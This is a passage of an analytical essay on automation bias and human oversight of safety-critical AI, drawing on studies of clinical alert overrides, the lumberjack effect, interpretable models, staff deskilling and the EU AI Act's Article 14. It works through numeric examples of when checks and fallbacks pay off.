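*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 alerts warning prescribers at a hospital in Alabama that a patient might be allergic to a drug. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them. When the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they still overrode 98.5 per cent.

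Many of these overrides were probably right. Only about 10 per cent of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, often after the hospital had recorded the allergy. But physicians told the researchers that they often expect the alerts and select a meaningless reason for overriding them. The records do not show whether a doctor read the warning and knew that the patient could tolerate the drug, or dismissed it out of habit.

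Severity seems to have mattered more in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 30 per cent of alerts for the slowest group and 39 per cent for the intermediate group. The rate varied more by specialty, from 4 per cent in emergency care to 57 per cent in rheumatology. The published counts also imply that clinicians overrode 60 per cent of alerts for patients with a previous painkiller of this type on record, but only about 4 per cent for other patients. Clinicians may have given far more weight to past use without obvious harm than to the genetic result.

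According to *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Sittig and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to accept alerts for patients who were over 65, took at least five drugs or had at least five chronic conditions. This need not conflict with Darla and colleagues' finding of lower trust in AI for critically ill patients, because accepting a warning is usually the cautious choice, as it was for Skitka's students when the computer warned of an overheating reactor.

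Staff have responded very differently to two systems that warn of sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Acknowledging an alert and evaluating one are different actions, and the systems differed in accuracy, design and hospital support. The danger of sepsis can't explain the gap, though, because the illness is equally deadly whichever system detects it.

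Hospital rules can have an even larger effect. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. Doctors went ahead with 99 per cent of the prescriptions when the software only displayed a reminder, 46 per cent when they had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 3 per cent when they had to revise it. The hospital may have used stricter rules for more dangerous errors, in which case the differences reflect both the rules and the danger of the errors.

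A change in the software's rules can make a trend misleading. In April 2024, pharmacists at the same hospital revised the dosage limits for a nasal spray given to children. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray each month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Between March and May, the share of all flagged prescriptions that doctors did not issue rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Someone who saw only these percentages might think the doctors had become more worried about harming patients.

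Workload is hard to separate from danger because sicker patients need more attention. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that override rates for one emergency department alert depended on both the number of patients and how ill they were. When many patients are critically ill, a doctor may override an alert because there is no time to read it, however dangerous the situation seems.

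Legal liability may also change with the severity of the harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people judged a doctor whose patient was harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose. As the title indicates, following the advice can reduce the doctor's liability. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might therefore follow AI more closely when a patient could die, even while trusting it less.

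A hospital could isolate the effect of perceived risk by randomly varying how prominently an allergy alert shows the severity of the patient's past reaction, while keeping the information and override rules the same. Workload and liability would be similar, on average, for both versions. Researchers could also ask some of the doctors right after they respond to the alert how likely they think the drug is to harm the patient and how bad that harm would be.

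## What do the findings mean for the design of safety-critical AI?

A hospital could get doctors to use dosing software more by advertising its accuracy, choosing a simpler program or banning manual dosing. But patients benefit only if doctors then make fewer harmful errors than they would without the software. Only some ways of increasing reliance achieve this, so designers have to measure safety as well as acceptance.

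### When the less accurate system gives better results

Suppose that people working alone are right in 90 per cent of cases, a simple system in 94 per cent and a complex one in 97 per cent. If 90 per cent of users follow the simple system and the others decide for themselves, the share of right decisions is

0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 90 = 93.6 per cent

If a share *f* of users follow the complex system, people make 90 + 7*f* per cent of decisions correctly. This exceeds the simple system's 93.6 per cent only if *f* is more than 3.6 ÷ 7, or about 51 per cent. If 40 per cent follow it, the figure is 92.8 per cent, so the hospital would do better with the simple system.

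The calculation assumes that people who do not follow a system perform as they would alone, and that followers accept everything the system recommends. If followers understood the simple system well enough to correct a third of its errors without adding new ones, they would be right in 96 per cent of cases. The complex system would then need about 77 per cent of users to follow it.

However, people may not prefer the simple system. In Haubitz and colleagues' forecasting experiment, participants gave advice less weight after learning that it came from an average. If only half of users followed the simple system, 29 per cent would need to follow the complex one for it to match the simple one. A hospital should therefore try both systems with its own staff before choosing, although this would delay the benefits of the better one.

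Encouraging people to follow a system leads to worse outcomes where they do better without it. In the earlier heparin table, persuading every doctor to trust the software in the dangerous cases would cause 20 more deaths.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how drivers came to expect too much of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which Tesla marketed partly as "Full Self-Driving Capability". US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers received no training with the update and could easily ignore the instructions.

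Drivers in these crashes used the software in ways it could not handle. We can't tell from the crashes whether the software was more dangerous than manual driving, since that depends on how many crashes it prevented. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, which for drivers could mean a test before they switch on a new feature. A test would be a nuisance for careful drivers and might put some people off a feature that would have made them safer.

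### How much of the decision to automate

A higher degree of automation tends to help people while the automation works and leave them worse off when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise the main evidence, Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and less awareness of what the system was doing.

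Onnasch and colleagues used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with manual performance after the automation broke down. In the six experiments that compared information automation with decision automation, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that people cope much worse with a breakdown if they have stopped choosing actions themselves. But only two of those six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and a rank correlation does not measure how large the losses were.

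Suppose a hospital can buy software that predicts how fast a patient's blood will clot, or software that also recommends a dose. While the software works, doctors get 97 per cent of doses right with the prediction and 99 per cent with the recommendation. When it fails, they get 80 per cent right if they have been choosing doses themselves, but only 40 per cent if they have been following recommendations. If *f* is the share of cases in which the software fails, recommendations are better when

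(1 − *f*) × 2 > *f* × 40

This is true if the software fails in less than about 4.8 per cent of cases. Making every wrong dose ten times as harmful would not change the threshold, because both sides of the inequality would grow by the same factor. If only the errors made during failures became ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall to about 0.5 per cent. The case for leaving the decision to the doctor is therefore strongest when automation is likely to fail in the most dangerous cases. However, if the software failed in 1 per cent of cases and all errors were equally harmful, leaving the decision to the doctor would lead to about 16 more wrong doses per thousand.

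It is unclear how well the lumberjack effect describes skilled work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, but the automation, which guided operators through a procedure, never did. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, and the operators' ratings agreed with the lumberjack effect. These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment refutes the effect, but they do not show that it holds in a control room, which Wickens and colleagues call an open issue.

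In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether anyone can predict performance in complex systems from experiments of this kind, because such systems behave in ways nobody can foresee. They would rather derive design principles from studies of complex work. A designer who agrees would still want to know what staff do when the automation fails, but would find out by making it fail in a realistic simulator.

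Keeping only the last step manual may be enough to keep people alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that people responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found and identified a target but the pilot released the weapon than when every step was automated. This supports keeping the pilot involved, but a pilot who responds faster will not necessarily notice when the computer has picked the wrong target.

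How much to automate also depends on the setting. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that automation has done well where designers can describe and control the surroundings, as with driverless trains. During the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, by contrast, the plant lost power and its written procedures no longer applied. Operators ran sensors on car batteries to find out what was happening. A hospital is somewhere between the two. It might let software adjust a routine infusion but have a doctor decide the dose when the patient is unlike those the software was tested on.

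### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Software can do most of a task for the user and still be simple in the sense that people can understand it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that important decisions call for models that people can understand. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Developers often add a second model to explain the black box, but Rudin thinks they should replace it instead.

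Rudin first argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than complex ones. She finds that simple and complex methods often do about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of arrests. COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from a Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

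The extra information also creates chances for error. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot properly allow for the omission. A doctor has the same problem if the patient had surgery yesterday and the software doesn't show whether the dose it recommends takes that into account.

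Understanding a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Seeing how the models worked helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Researchers also found that a neural network for reading X-rays used the word "portable" on the image, which described the machine and not the patient. A model with that flaw could fail in a hospital with different equipment.

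Rudin's other main objection is that added explanations can be false. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent. She concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Her conclusion is more convincing about the explanation than about the black box, because a hospital can measure how often a black box gets doses wrong without any explanation of how it works.

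In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London defends this kind of reliance on accuracy in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. If a black box saves more patients in a good trial, more patients would die if doctors refused to use it because nobody can explain it. However, a trial covers only the hospitals and patients that took part, and understanding a model can help people notice when it is about to fail somewhere new.

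Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to, because London's argument matters most when the black box is more accurate, which Rudin thinks is rare. She acknowledges that deep learning brought large gains in image analysis, but expects that some interpretable models can match it there. Her best examples use tables of data, so they support a simple heparin model more than a simple model that reads scans. People value interpretability more when the stakes are high but lean towards accuracy when they have to choose between the two, so public opinion does not settle the matter either.

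Rudin proposes two rules. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task. This rule seems worthwhile for dosing software because it would show a hospital how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an interpretable model. Rudin admits that building interpretable models takes skill and computing time, and that companies make less money from a model anyone can copy. The hospital would also have to test whether its doctors catch more errors with the interpretable model, because interpretability won't improve safety if doctors don't use it.

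### Making checks cheap and independent

People check more when errors could do serious harm, but a check does little good if it relies on the same wrong information as the automation. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737 that crashed while approaching Amsterdam in 2009. The crew knew that the captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. A second altimeter supplied the first officer's instruments, but the crew did not realise that the automatic throttle was still using data from the failed one. The throttle gave the plane too little thrust, and it stalled. The throttle's display did not reveal the problem because it showed the same message for what the throttle was doing and for what the crew expected it to do.

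An independent measurement was available, but nothing compared it with the one the throttle was using. Designers should therefore make automation compare its inputs with a second source where one exists, and show which source it is using. This costs money and produces false alarms. Suppose a system warns staff whenever two records of a patient's weight differ. If the difference is harmless for 5 patients in 1,000 and due to a dangerous error for 1 in 1,000, five out of six warnings will be false.

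Some independent checks are worth making only when an error would be serious. In the earlier heparin example, a doctor who recalculated the dose using the weight on record caught 63 per cent of the software's errors. Suppose that weighing the patient takes another two minutes of staff time and raises this to 90 per cent. If the software is wrong for 1 patient in 100, weighing is worthwhile once the average loss from a wrong dose is equivalent to more than 2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.27), or about 741 minutes of staff time. Weighing the patient would therefore make sense for heparin but probably not for vitamin C.

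Checks are also easier if the screen shows the patient's weight, the date staff measured it and the latest clotting test next to the recommended dose. NASA training slides recommend transparency as a way to reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. But in the experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles, people with a more transparent aid checked less and were no more accurate. A screen should therefore show evidence that could reveal an error, such as a weight measured three years ago, and not just reasons for accepting the dose.

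Another option is to have doctors choose a dose before they see the software's. The intensive care doctors in Festor and colleagues' study did this and said they would stop most of the unsafe recommendations. Answering first may help less when people can no longer see the evidence. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments, where this was the case, participants answered first but usually deferred to a robot's random advice. Answering first also takes time in every case, including the great majority in which the software is right, so hospitals might reserve it for decisions where a mistake could kill and the evidence remains available.

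### Showing reliability in the conditions at hand

People seem to lower their trust mainly when they see automation perform badly, and may not know that it does worse in dangerous conditions. The overall error rate of the heparin software in the earlier table would mislead a doctor treating a patient in the dangerous group. The screen should show the software's record for patients like the current one, along with the doctors' record, because the doctor has to choose whether to rely on the software or on their own judgment.

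A hospital would need about 2,500 dangerous cases dosed by the software and another 2,500 dosed by hand to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the software's 8 per cent error rate in such cases and the doctors' 6 per cent. The software should show how many cases each figure is based on. If it has been right for all 20 patients with a rare condition, it should display "20 out of 20" rather than "100 per cent", because software with a 14 per cent error rate would be right for all 20 about one time in twenty.

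Automation can also warn people when it leaves the conditions it can handle. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who used an automated car in a driving simulator. During each of four drives, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Traffic was light or heavy, and the car either warned the driver to brake or gave no warning.

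Whether the car gave a warning affected drivers' trust more than the traffic did. However, the trust score averaged the answers to three questions, one of which was whether the driver could understand the system. A warning could change that answer without changing how much the driver trusted the car. Even accurate warnings carry a risk, because people who get used to them may assume that all is well when there is no warning. Designers therefore have to test how often the automation fails without detecting the failure, and how people respond to its warnings.

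### When to require a check

A hospital has good reason to require a check when an error could kill, the check is likely to catch the error, and staff would probably skip the check if it were optional. Staff may skip it because months without an accident have made the danger seem remote, or because somebody else would bear most of the loss from an error. Reminders alone may do little, since doctors at the Shanghai hospital went ahead with nearly all the prescriptions for which the software only displayed a reminder.

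Required checks take time that staff could spend on other patients. If a hospital orders 200 heparin doses a day and the software gets 1 per cent of them wrong, a one-minute check of each dose that catches 90 per cent of errors takes 200 minutes a day and catches about two errors.

The action that the rule requires matters as much as having a rule. Physicians at the Alabama hospital often gave a meaningless reason for overriding an allergy alert, and they could click "checked" just as thoughtlessly. A weight that a nurse measured today is harder to fake. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) suggests detection tests, which can show whether staff miss the same errors as the automated checker. A hospital could add known errors to a sample of recommendations, but it would have to make sure that none of the errors reached a patient.

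A rule can also be too strict. If software blocks every dose it flags as wrong, doctors can't correct its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues found harmful mistakes both in the US Army's use of the Patriot missile-defence system, which favoured the machine's judgement, and in the US Navy's use of AEGIS, which favoured the human's. A hospital that blocks certain doses should therefore let a second doctor release them, and count how often the software was wrong.

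### A fallback for when the automation fails

Doctors still have to treat patients when AI software breaks down, and they may have become worse at doing so without it. Gan and Gan report that after hospitals introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found them fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was observational, so changes in their patients or their effort could also explain the drop.

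Gan and Gan's model shows how a better automated checker can leave staff less able to find errors when it fails. In the model, an organisation uses a checker and also pays to maintain its staff's skill at finding errors. The more errors the checker helps to find, the less the organisation gains from extra staff skill while the checker is working, so it may spend less on that skill. In their illustration, staff using the best checker detect 99.3 per cent of errors, compared with 86.8 per cent for staff using the weakest. But staff with the best checker do no routine practice, and when it first fails they detect only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for staff with the weakest.

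These figures come from assumptions, not from a real workplace. The organisation in the model also foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because a better checker reduces its total expected cost. Ensuring that staff detect at least half of errors during any breakdown would raise its costs by about 15 per cent with the best checker. Accepting this increase could make sense if errors during a breakdown could kill many people.

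Organisations need to start training before a breakdown occurs. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each month and new training takes effect in the fourth month, they must start with about 1.37 times the skill they need (1 ÷ 0.9³) to still have enough just before the training takes effect. A quicker remedy is to have staff raise the alarm on weaker evidence. In Gan and Gan's illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 per cent raises the detection rate at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but also leads to many more needless investigations.

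A simple fallback is useful if the work can't stop, people do better with the fallback than without help, and it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. A printed dosing card meets these conditions for heparin. If the software is unavailable for 1,000 out of 100,000 doses, doctors with a 5 per cent error rate will get 50 wrong. With a card that is wrong for 3 per cent of patients, they will get 30 wrong. The hospital has to keep the card up to date and have doctors practise with it, or they may struggle to use it when they need it. An automated forklift doesn't need this kind of fallback if it can simply stop.

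### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output and override it. Those people must also be able to halt it "in a safe state", which is harder for software that is treating a patient than for a forklift.

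These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Dosing software that counts as a medical device would usually fall under Annex I.

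The regulation exempts machinery from the Act's main requirements, but the European Commission must add comparable ones to the machinery law by August 2028. The Commission must also take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation safety rules. Most systems on sale before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

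Article 14 comes closest to requiring an independent check in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although law enforcement, migration and border authorities can be exempt. If each person misses 10 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. But if both see the same blurred photograph, the second person could easily miss half of the false matches that the first missed. Together they would then miss 5 per cent, while taking twice the staff time of a single check.

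For other high-risk systems, the Act relies more on people knowing their own weaknesses. Developers must enable the people in charge to "remain aware" of automation bias. But Gan and Gan cite research in which training and instructions failed to prevent this bias, even in experts. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital could meet the awareness requirement with a warning on the screen and still leave its doctors too little time to check.

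The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Gan and Gan, the Act does not specify how those people should keep their skills once AI does the routine work. Organisations have a separate duty to promote their staff's general knowledge of AI, but since July 2026 they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it.

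Older safety-critical industries have more specific rules. To stay active, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a yearly test. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Even these rules can leave out the skill needed when automation fails. In 2016, US government auditors found that the aviation regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation stay proficient at flying by hand, and had limited ability to find out how often they fly that way.
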